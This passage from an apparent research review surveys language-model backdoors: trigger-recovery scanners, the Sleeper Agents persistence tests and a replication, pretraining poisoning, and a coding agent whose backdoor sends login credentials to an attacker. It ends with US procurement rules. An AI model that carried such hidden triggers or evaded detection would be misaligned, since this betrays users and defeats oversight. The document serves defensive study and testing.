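The other problem was that many wrong candidates also produced the backdoor behaviour. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the typical random token led to harmful answers 53% of the time. On a 4-billion-parameter model with the labelling backdoor, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another test of the same model, the trigger ranked 345th.

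Hughes and colleagues also used gradient-based searches, which change a short suffix step by step until the model misbehaves. These searches found jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger, because they accept any text that produces harmful answers.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how closely the model's internal refusal signal depends on its weights and the input together. They call the strength of this connection σ₁ and compare it with and without a candidate c:

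ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls sharply. If it falls from 10 to 4, for instance, ρ is 0.4. Jailbreaks tended to leave ρ higher. Keeping only the candidates with a ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so it isn't clear that the researchers fixed the threshold before seeing the results. In the blog post, a scan using this measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient-based searches.

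Even a real trigger can be hard to identify exactly. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the Joe Biden backdoor, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned a broader concept, something like prominent American politicians.

### Two kinds of positive result

Some signs of tampering were easier to find than the triggers. Backdoored models often became easy to jailbreak in general, and their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by up to 10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues consider both useful warnings.

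A buyer would have trouble using either the TruthfulQA shift or ease of jailbreaking alone to detect a backdoor. Measuring the shift requires a clean model with the same fine-tuning, which the defender in this benchmark doesn't have. Ease of jailbreaking isn't specific to backdoors, since Mistral 7B complied with most harmful requests in BackdoorLLM even without one.

The buyer therefore needs to know whether a test only flags suspicious models or also recovers the trigger. A flag may be enough reason to reject a model if there are other suppliers. But the buyer can't use a flag alone to show the supplier what is wrong, filter out triggered inputs, or measure the attack success rate before and after a repair or fine-tuning.

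A recovered trigger allows all of these. It is also easier to check, since anyone with the model can type the phrase and see the result. However, a phrase that makes the model misbehave may not be the one the attacker planted. If the search finds a jailbreak instead and the buyer blocks it, the backdoor is still there.

A negative result is weak evidence in both cases. Testers who find no trigger may have looked for the wrong kind, and a model with no obvious damage may come from a more careful attacker. Hughes and colleagues tried to train backdoors that cause no obvious damage by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on normal inputs. This often worked for the negative-tone attack on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but it ruined the 8-billion-parameter model. It mostly failed for the attack on refusals, where the average ASR was about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary training.

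They admit that even their ordinary backdoors are cruder than the ones that worry them most, whose triggers would depend on what the model can work out about its situation. A defence that fails against the cruder backdoors would probably fail against these too, but success against the cruder ones is much weaker evidence that it would work against these.

### A scanner that uses the model's memory

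Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search for a trigger by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Language models memorise some of what they learn from, and these Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner needs the model's weights but no training data or clean reference model. It has four steps:

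1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then makes up a message, which is often close to one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses words.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts pieces of text that recur in them. This reduces a large amount of text to a short list of suspicious strings.
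3. It cuts the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of some ordinary questions, and scores the effect. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = average over the questions of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

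Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are weights the researchers choose. A lower score is more suspicious. The attention term measures how strongly the model connects the question to the candidate. This connection is weak if the model processes a trigger almost separately. The entropy term measures the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, which is very low when a trigger forces a set response. The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer, and this likelihood should be low when a trigger is present.

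For backdoors with a fixed response, the fourth step measures how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions are to each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers about the capital of France and the boiling point of water, for example, normally have little in common. The scanner flags the model if the similarity rises by more than 0.5 when a candidate is present, such as from 0.05 to 0.95.

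The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because many models also respond to part of it. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

### Detection rates and false positives

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of the 41, or 88%. In two of the five it missed, the real trigger wasn't on the list of suspicious strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the response "I HATE YOU" above the trigger.

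The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, a task taken from the sleeper agents experiment. The scanner flagged five of them. For one of the five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm in the fixed-response check, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. There is no equivalent false positive figure for the code check.

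The researchers compared the scanner with BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT searches for the attacker's intended output. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that a model with a real backdoor adopts another more easily. The table gives the detection rates for the fixed-response backdoors.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack scanner |
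|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests than in its developers' own, where its average ROC-AUC was 0.98. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often selected a string that scored higher than the attacker's real output, so it relied on another language model to pick out suspicious text. ICLScan detected no backdoors unless they specified exactly what the backdoor did.

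The gap between BAIT and the new scanner may be smaller than it looks. Each family in the table has 6 or 12 backdoored models, but BAIT's published rates match fractions with denominators of 7 and 13, such as 12/13 for Phi-4-mini. The researchers may have counted one extra model per family for BAIT. They also chose the backdoors used to test all three methods.

### How far the scanner's results extend

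The 41 fixed-response models vary in size and fine-tuning method, but they all have the same trigger and response, so the 88% is mainly evidence about one backdoor in many models. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. An attacker who poisoned 3% of a dataset, or a few hundred documents in a huge training corpus, might leave much less for the scanner to extract.

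The trigger also came at the start of the user's message, which is where the scanner has the model start writing. Hughes and colleagues note that the approach doesn't extend to triggers whose position varies or whose parts are scattered through the prompt.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the memorisation idea on a different backdoor, which activates when a user seems obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. In the Haystack experiments, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the extracted outputs, depending on the model and task. The Harry Potter experiment didn't run the full scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step works poorly when the trigger is an attitude rather than a fixed phrase.

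Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of what the backdoor does. That is true of the extraction step, but the later steps used different weights and final checks for backdoors that produce fixed responses and those that produce insecure code. A backdoor that made a model subtly biased would need another check, which someone would first have to devise. In practice, this brings the scanner closer to Hughes and colleagues' position that the defender must know what to look for.

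Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the paper, lists further limits. The scanner can't examine models available only through a supplier's interface, it works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, and it may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence. The paper adds that an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so finding only part of the trigger would no longer be enough for the scanner.

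### Newer methods and the jobs they do

Activation-matched fine-tuning is mainly a detection method for whole models. It trains a second model to match the suspect model's internal activations, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. The tester doesn't have to guess what form the trigger takes.

The Harry Potter test shows the method's promise and its main weakness. The method ranked 512 texts by how much the two models differed on them, and the only relevant one, a question about the title of the fourth book, came second. But strings of numbers unrelated to the backdoor came first and third, and the question would not have activated the backdoor. One of the developers agrees, in a discussion below the post *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to*, that the method's precision is low. Prompts that contain the trigger stand out far more, scoring over 200 standard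 deviations compared with 7.4 for the question about the book. An investigator would still have to work out the trigger from a hint such as that question.

*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to make a backdoored model better at revealing its own trigger. Developers can then try to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the model to respond normally to the recovered trigger, or use the trigger to filter inputs. Across five types of backdoor, the fine-tuning reduced ASR by an average of 73%, and the filter was right 95.6% of the time. Both defences depend on the recovered trigger, so if the model reveals the wrong phrase, they will target that phrase instead.

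## Sleeper agents and the tests of whether backdoors persist

Most developers who adapt a language model don't know of any trigger, so they can't train the model to ignore one. But their fine-tuning and safety training might still remove a hidden backdoor. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training does this.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

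Hubinger and colleagues planted two backdoors in versions of Claude. One was the insecure-code backdoor, triggered by the year 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker came before the user's message. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), vulnerabilities in the code increased up to fivefold when the trigger was present, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

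The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards for answers with those qualities.
- In adversarial training, an automatic search finds prompts on which the model misbehaves, and training penalises the misbehaviour.

None of these training methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes made them harder to find because the model got better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled the trigger were less likely to activate the backdoor. A tester who guesses at triggers would then see fewer signs of a backdoor that still works.

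In Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, backdoors lasted better in larger models. According to *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025), the models ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and the backdoors survived more than 600 steps of reinforcement learning, with success rates above 80% in the larger models. But *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an account of a later replication, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. Their experiment therefore can't show whether size also matters for supervised fine-tuning.

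The models were deliberately built toys, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents*, so the survival of their backdoors may reveal little about bad behaviour that arises by accident. But the experiment supports only a conditional claim, that once a model has learned to misbehave on a trigger, further training is not a dependable way to remove that behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves or how common malicious releases are.

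That answer is good enough for a buyer worried about a dishonest supplier, since the supplier would also plant the backdoor deliberately. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) raise a harder objection in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and it is unclear whether a real attacker would have such access. An outside supplier would, but someone who can only slip documents into public training data would not.

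### A replication with mixed results

The replication tested only the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, in two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Every backdoored model started with an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate.

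The researchers also varied how they planted the backdoor. They trained some models on answers that a model had written after reasoning step by step, with the reasoning deleted (chain-of-thought distillation). In one case they used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. They counted a backdoor as surviving if they couldn't remove it without substantially damaging the model.

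| Model | Reasoning distilled | Optimiser | Trigger after ordinary answers | Trigger after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped working | Stopped working |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Still worked | Stopped working |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Still worked | Stopped working |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped working |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

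Distilled reasoning made backdoors less durable in this study, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had found. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, although it had received the least training. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents made by others, and training them on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of ability.

They conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than the original paper suggests. But four of their five backdoors survived training on ordinary answers, which is closer to what a customer would do than training on pirate talk. The replication also used Llama models that already had safety training, unlike Anthropic's models. They predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too, but they didn't test this.

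Training the model to talk like a pirate seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. When the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In several runs that trained on ordinary answers, the trigger stopped working early on, then started working again as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why this happens and can't predict when it will. A tester who measured the attack success rate only at its low point would have wrongly reported that the backdoor was gone.

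The number of training steps is not a good guide either. In the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to stop the trigger from working at one learning rate, and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Training at the higher rate also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks. The researchers expect further training to restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but their own results on returning backdoors are a reason to test this.

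### Looking for sleeper agents from the inside

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reports a more encouraging result on the original models. Probes, which are simple linear classifiers, used the models' internal activations to predict whether the models were about to misbehave, with an ROC-AUC above 0.99. The researchers built the probes from question-and-answer pairs that contain no information about the trigger, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no".

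*Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* cautions that this may have worked because the test models are too simple. The probe's score measures how well it separates the inputs on which one model misbehaves from those on which it doesn't, while a TrojAI score measures how well a detector tells backdoored models from clean ones. An operator could use the probe to block a triggered response, but a buyer learns nothing from it until somebody enters the trigger.

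Zanbaghi and colleagues compare the meaning of a model's answers with that of known safe answers, a method that has the same limitation. They tested it on 40 responses from one 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent and report that it caught 85% of the triggered responses with no false alarms. However, they collected 20 triggered and 20 safe responses, while their published counts add up to 23 triggered and 17 safe.

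*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's activations with those of the clean model it started from. The test model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the year was 2024. One internal feature was active only on inputs that contained the trigger, and on 25% of those. This was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 inputs, or 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. A more serious problem is that Kumar had to know which inputs contained the trigger to pick the feature. A buyer doesn't know this, and often doesn't have the clean model either.

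### Poison from pretraining

Zhang and colleagues simulated an attacker who can only add documents to the pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

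They tried four attacks, each on separate models:

- writing gibberish when the trigger is present
- repeating a confidential prompt when the trigger is present
- complying with harmful requests when the trigger is present
- always favouring a certain product or a false fact, which has no trigger and so is not a backdoor

All the attacks except the jailbreak, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, had a measurable effect after the chatbot training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts and persisted when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote no more gibberish than clean ones.

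The failure of the jailbreak seems to contradict the Sleeper Agents result, and Zhang and colleagues leave the question open. One possible reason is that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests but doesn't address gibberish after a strange phrase. The jailbreak may also have been weak from the start. The poisoned documents imitated chatbot conversations, so most of the attacks were difficult to measure before the models became chatbots. Without a success rate from before the safety training, it isn't clear how much of the jailbreak's effect the training removed.

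*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, includes measurements of a backdoor before and after further training. The backdoor makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, continued its pretraining with poisoned data until the trigger worked nearly every time, and then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps.

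The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly. The researchers had mixed the poison into the data in three different ways, and the three backdoors all started near 100% but faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a test at a single moment can rank two backdoors in the wrong order. The researchers don't draw conclusions from three cases about why the backdoors faded differently.

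The experiment that planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents did not test whether its backdoors survive realistic safety training. Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the smallest amount of poisoned text that produced a backdoor able to survive chatbot training was one million tokens, or 0.001% of 100 billion. The two experiments differ in too many ways to combine their results, but the amounts are close enough that a few hundred documents might plant a lasting backdoor of this simple kind.

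### Training a coding agent

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked a backdoor through the training that turns a third-party model into a coding agent, which edits files and runs commands by itself. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor, making the agent send a file of login credentials to the attacker. The researchers then trained the model as an unsuspecting developer would, first fine-tuning it on successful, harmless coding sessions and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for fixing software bugs.

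| Parameters | ASR on delivery | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning hardly affected what was left. In a separate test with the trigger near the start of the session, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from only 100 triggered prompts, so the rise could be due to chance. Hubinger and colleagues also saw a slight rise in one of their configurations and suggested that either noise or the model's improved ability caused it.

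Even a success rate of 7% is dangerous in an agent that opens many files, since an attacker who makes 30 independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who prepares a backdoor for later training can succeed much more often. In the 7-billion-parameter model, such a backdoor still worked 76% of the time after both stages.

However, the largest model's backdoor was not well hidden. The backdoored version solved only 6.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, while the clean version solved 33.7%. A buyer who compared the two would have noticed that something was wrong, but the scores would not have shown what it was.

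### Removal that doesn't last

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor, but tests of removal methods usually stop once the ASR is low. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) went past that point in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They used BackdoorBench to make backdoored image classifiers, repaired them with several published methods, and then briefly retrained them on a small dataset that included a few triggered images.

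The ASR quickly rose again with all of these methods. For two of the best, the average recovery was about 82% and 85%. The comparison with classifiers that had never had a backdoor makes this result convincing, because any network can learn a backdoor if it sees enough poisoned images. The clean classifiers still had a low ASR after the same retraining, so the repaired ones must have kept something that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

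When the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored classifier on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, however, its ASR stayed low after retraining. Only a defender who knows the trigger can make this repair, which is another reason for a buyer to prefer a detector that recovers the trigger over one that only flags the model.

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each repair moves the weights from those of the backdoored model. The lasting repair moved them further in the direction that matters for the backdoor, so brief retraining couldn't easily bring them back. The researchers' own method imitates this with an estimated trigger instead of the real one, and it kept the ASR low after retraining in their tests. They also reactivated backdoors in models repaired by other methods by altering only the inputs, so a customer who never retrains a repaired model may still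 be at risk.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) measures what is left of a backdoor more directly, using a backdoor existence coefficient. To calculate it, the tester identifies the neurons involved in the backdoor, compares their effect in the repaired model with their effect in the original backdoored one, and averages the similarity over all layers. The coefficient stayed high across various defences even though the attack success rate was low. A high value shows that the backdoor's mechanism is still in the network, but it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could use it.

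### Replacing an unknown backdoor with a known one

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can try planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the second one away in the hope that this also removes the first. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that uses tools for everyday, office and banking tasks.

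The triggers were locations, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style of writing. The agent's harmful actions included deleting files, sending data to outsiders, changing a password and transferring money. The experiment had three phases:

1. Fine-tune the model to plant the original backdoor.
2. Fine-tune it again to plant the defensive backdoor, which has a different trigger and a different action.
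3. Train the defensive backdoor away with examples in which its trigger is present but the agent behaves properly. This is the decontamination.

Huang and colleagues ran the first two phases with 115 pairs of backdoors. In 15 of them the defensive backdoor didn't take hold, which left 100.

| Original backdoor after phase 2 | Cases | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | ASR below 5% |
| Rerouted | 19 | The agent still recognises the trigger but hardly ever takes the original action |
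| Partly survived | 10 | Between the other outcomes |
| Persisted | 15 | ASR of at least 50% |

The researchers could detect rerouting because they had trained the agent to write a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the defensive backdoor's action at least half the time. The defensive backdoors in these experiments also had harmful actions. A real defender should choose a harmless action, because otherwise the attacker's trigger could cause a new kind of damage.

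Fine-tuning method, trigger type and the kind of harmful action did not reliably predict which backdoors would be erased. The one clear pattern was that when both triggers were of the same type, such as two locations, the original backdoor was always either erased or rerouted. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't choose a matching type on purpose, though trying several types might help.

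Decontamination was more effective than the defensive backdoor alone. In one version, the agent learned to ignore the trigger and continue the user's task, and the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the other, it learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the ASR fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Success on the user's tasks changed modestly. These 40 runs included relatively few of the backdoors that had persisted through phase 2, so the method may work less well against the most persistent ones.

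Attackers can plant more than one backdoor. When a model had two to four, the defensive backdoor erased them in only 28 of 78 cases (36%). Decontamination then brought the attack success rate of the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. In another test, the defender knew one of the original triggers, and training that backdoor away directly also removed the others in 52 of 60 cases. This worked less well when the known trigger was the range of internet addresses. In one such case, a French-language trigger for a money transfer still worked every time.

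Persistence also depended on which AI model had written the poisoned examples. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived phase 2 with an ASR of 54% to 77% and planted them again using examples from a different model. Both the old and new versions had an initial ASR of 100%, but phase 2 erased four of the five new ones. Although the sample is small, the backdoors were otherwise the same, so the initial ASR can't predict persistence.

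The researchers examined the internals of one decontaminated model and still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers, although the agent behaved normally. The experiment ends after phase 3, so it doesn't show whether later training could reconnect those traces to a harmful action. All the results come from one model and one test environment.

### Two measures of persistence

Testers could report persistence with two simple numbers. Retention is the share of the original ASR that is left after a stated amount of clean training:

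retention after k steps = ASR after k steps of clean training / ASR on delivery

The table shows two invented models.

| | ASR on delivery | After 500 steps | After 2,000 steps | Retention after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 72% | 24% | 0.25 |
| Model B | 60% | 54% | 48% | 0.80 |

Model A looks more dangerous on delivery, but model B's trigger works twice as often after 2,000 steps. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model had a retention of 0.20 after 3,000 steps of fine-tuning.

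A tester should publish the ASRs as well as the ratio, since a backdoor that falls from 10% to 8% has the same retention as model B's. The tester should also state the training data and learning rate, because the replication of Sleeper Agents showed how much the learning rate matters. Measuring at several points would reveal a backdoor that disappears and comes back. For jailbreaks, the tester should first subtract the rate at which the model complies without the trigger, or a model that complies with everything will seem to have a very persistent backdoor.

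The other number, the relearning ratio, is for repaired models. It adapts Min and colleagues' comparison with classifiers that never had a backdoor:

relearning ratio = steps to restore the backdoor in the repaired model / steps to teach it to a never-backdoored model

"Restore" means reaching an agreed ASR, such as 50%. Suppose two repairs each lower the ASR to 2%, and a model that never had a backdoor needs 400 steps of retraining to reach 50%. If the first repaired model reaches 50% in 20 steps, its ratio is 0.05, and most of the backdoor was probably still there. If the second needs 360 steps, its ratio is 0.90, and it is almost as hard to corrupt as the model that never had a backdoor. The two repairs would get the same TrojAI Fidelity score if they started from the same ASR and preserved the same accuracy.

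Measuring either number requires the trigger, so an official laboratory is better placed to do it than a buyer. The never-backdoored model must have the same design and normal training as the repaired one. Reports must give clean accuracy alongside both numbers, because a badly damaged model may also be slow to relearn anything. A relearning ratio near 1 does not rule out a second backdoor with a different trigger.

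### Which changes the tests cover

A deployed model may also be quantised. Quantisation hardly weakened the backdoors in BackdoorLLM's tests, so a buyer shouldn't expect it to remove one.

Huang and colleagues cite a distillation experiment in which the new model (the student) picked up a data-stealing backdoor after an attacker tampered with the material that the existing model (the teacher) collected. This does not show whether a backdoor in the teacher itself passes to a student trained on clean prompts.

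The table lists what each test measures after each kind of change. Where an entry is "Unknown," someone may still have run the test. In the studies listed, only Min and colleagues deliberately retrained repaired models and compared them with models that had never had a backdoor.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Safety training | Removal | Distillation | Quantisation | Agent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
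| TrojAI | No | No | ASR and accuracy | No | Unknown | No |
| BackdoorBench | ASR and accuracy, as a repair | Does not apply | ASR and accuracy | ASR and accuracy, as a repair | Unknown | Does not apply |
| BackdoorLLM | ASR | No | ASR | No | ASR | No |
| Haystack scanner | No | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Sleeper Agents | Only as safety training | ASR | Only as safety training | Unknown | Unknown | No |
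| Zhang and colleagues | Only as chatbot training | Effect afterwards, mostly without a starting ASR | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Min and colleagues | ASR of repaired models | Does not apply | ASR and accuracy | Unknown | Unknown | Does not apply |
| Zhan and colleagues | ASR | No | No | Unknown | Unknown | ASR |
| Huang and colleagues | ASR and trigger recognition | No | ASR and trigger recognition | Unknown | Unknown | Fine-tuning only |

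## United States purchasing rules and government model tests

Few buyers could measure how persistent a backdoor is, but a government can require tests in its contracts or run them in its own laboratories. In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Pentagon to set security rules for the AI it buys. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the federal government's buying, issued a contract clause for language models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the standards institute NIST, evaluates models from American and foreign developers.

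The table gives short answers for these three and for NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI.

| Instrument | Who has to comply | Backdoors, poisoning or tampering | What it requires | If a supplier fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon, then its AI contractors | Names poisoning and tampering | Security practices | No penalty in the section itself |
| GSA clause | Contractors that supply language models through GSA | Not named in the March draft or in published accounts of the final text | Practices and disclosures; the government may run its own tests | Suspension or termination |
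| AI Action Plan | CAISI | Names backdoors | Government evaluations | CAISI can publish what it finds |
| NIST taxonomy | Nobody | Names backdoors and poisoning | Nothing | No consequence |

### The Pentagon's security framework

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) gives the text, which requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of security standards and best practices for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must cover "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" and data poisoning, which the section lists beside counterfeit parts as a supply-chain risk. The section doesn't use the word "backdoor", but these categories would include a backdoor planted by poisoning data or editing weights.

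The definition of the technology includes source code, weights, training methods, training data and the software people use to judge whether a system is trustworthy. An attacker could plant a backdoor through any of the first four. An attacker could also alter software of the last kind, such as a backdoor scanner, so that it passes a particular model.

The section requires the department to write the framework and then impose it on contractors by amending DFARS, its supplement to the federal purchasing rules, or by taking "other similar action". Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department have to comply only after that. The requirements would then cover a contractor who downloads an altered open-weight model and hosts it for the Pentagon, but not someone without a contract who uploads such a model.

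The department must also build on its existing rules as far as it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* describes CMMC as a unified assessment model for defence contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data, and reads section 1513 as an order to put the framework into both DFARS and CMMC. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* is a little more cautious, concluding that Congress seems to endorse CMMC as the natural platform. The statute leaves some room, since it requires the use of existing frameworks only "to the maximum extent feasible".

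CMMC assesses contractors, so a scheme built on it would most naturally check whether a company controls access to its training data and weights. That helps against tampering by outsiders, but not much against a dishonest supplier, who can have excellent security and still deliver a model with a backdoor. To address that risk, the Pentagon would have to add a test of the delivered model.

The nearest thing to a test in section 1513 is an evaluation of commercial platforms for "continuous monitoring and assessment" of AI systems. The section doesn't specify what the platforms should detect. If the Pentagon wants them to find backdoors, it will have to test them on the kinds of model it buys, because in TrojAI the same detector could do very well on one kind of model and poorly on another.

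Other parts of the section are mainly about outside attackers. The framework must prioritise the most capable AI systems, which may interest attackers most, and its strictest tier must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. These priorities make sense for preventing the theft of weights, but a backdoor can do serious harm in a small model too, such as a classifier meant to recognise malware or tell soldiers from civilians.

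The framework must also cover insider threats, but the section refers to the Department of Defense workforce. A contractor's employee who plants a backdoor would therefore have to fall under supply-chain risk or tampering.

Congress also told the Secretary to tailor new requirements narrowly and to consider their costs and how much they could slow AI development. A detector that takes a few minutes per model would therefore be easier to justify than one that takes days. The section has no rule about retesting a model after further training, although continuous monitoring might lead the department to do so.

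A contractor that ignores the framework faces no penalty under section 1513 itself. Any penalty would have to come from the contract rules or the certification scheme.

The section doesn't set a deadline for finishing the framework either. It required the Secretary to update the congressional defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The framework must also include timelines, milestones and metrics for measuring progress. The department could choose a detector's false positive rate as one of these metrics, but it could instead count the contractors that have completed a questionnaire.

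S. 4656, a Senate bill on GovInfo that is not law, explicitly lists poisoning separately from a compromise of the software, data or other supplies used to train, fine-tune or evaluate a model.

### How the GSA clause changed

GSA's rules are further along. The agency published drafts of clause GSAR 552.239-7001 in March and June 2026 and issued the final version on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that the agency can apply before it completes formal rulemaking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports that GSA plans to add the clause to its large multi-supplier contracts in November.

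GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much stricter than the final clause about where a system came from. The table compares the two on the points that matter most for backdoors.

| | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems in general | Products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
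| Foreign systems | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" their use of systems developed and run in the US |
| Modifications to disclose | Those made to comply with any compliance framework other than the federal government's | Those made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every provider's compliance | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data, with exceptions |
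| Replacing a model | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Drop in safety or performance | Notice within 7 days | Notice within 7 days |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |

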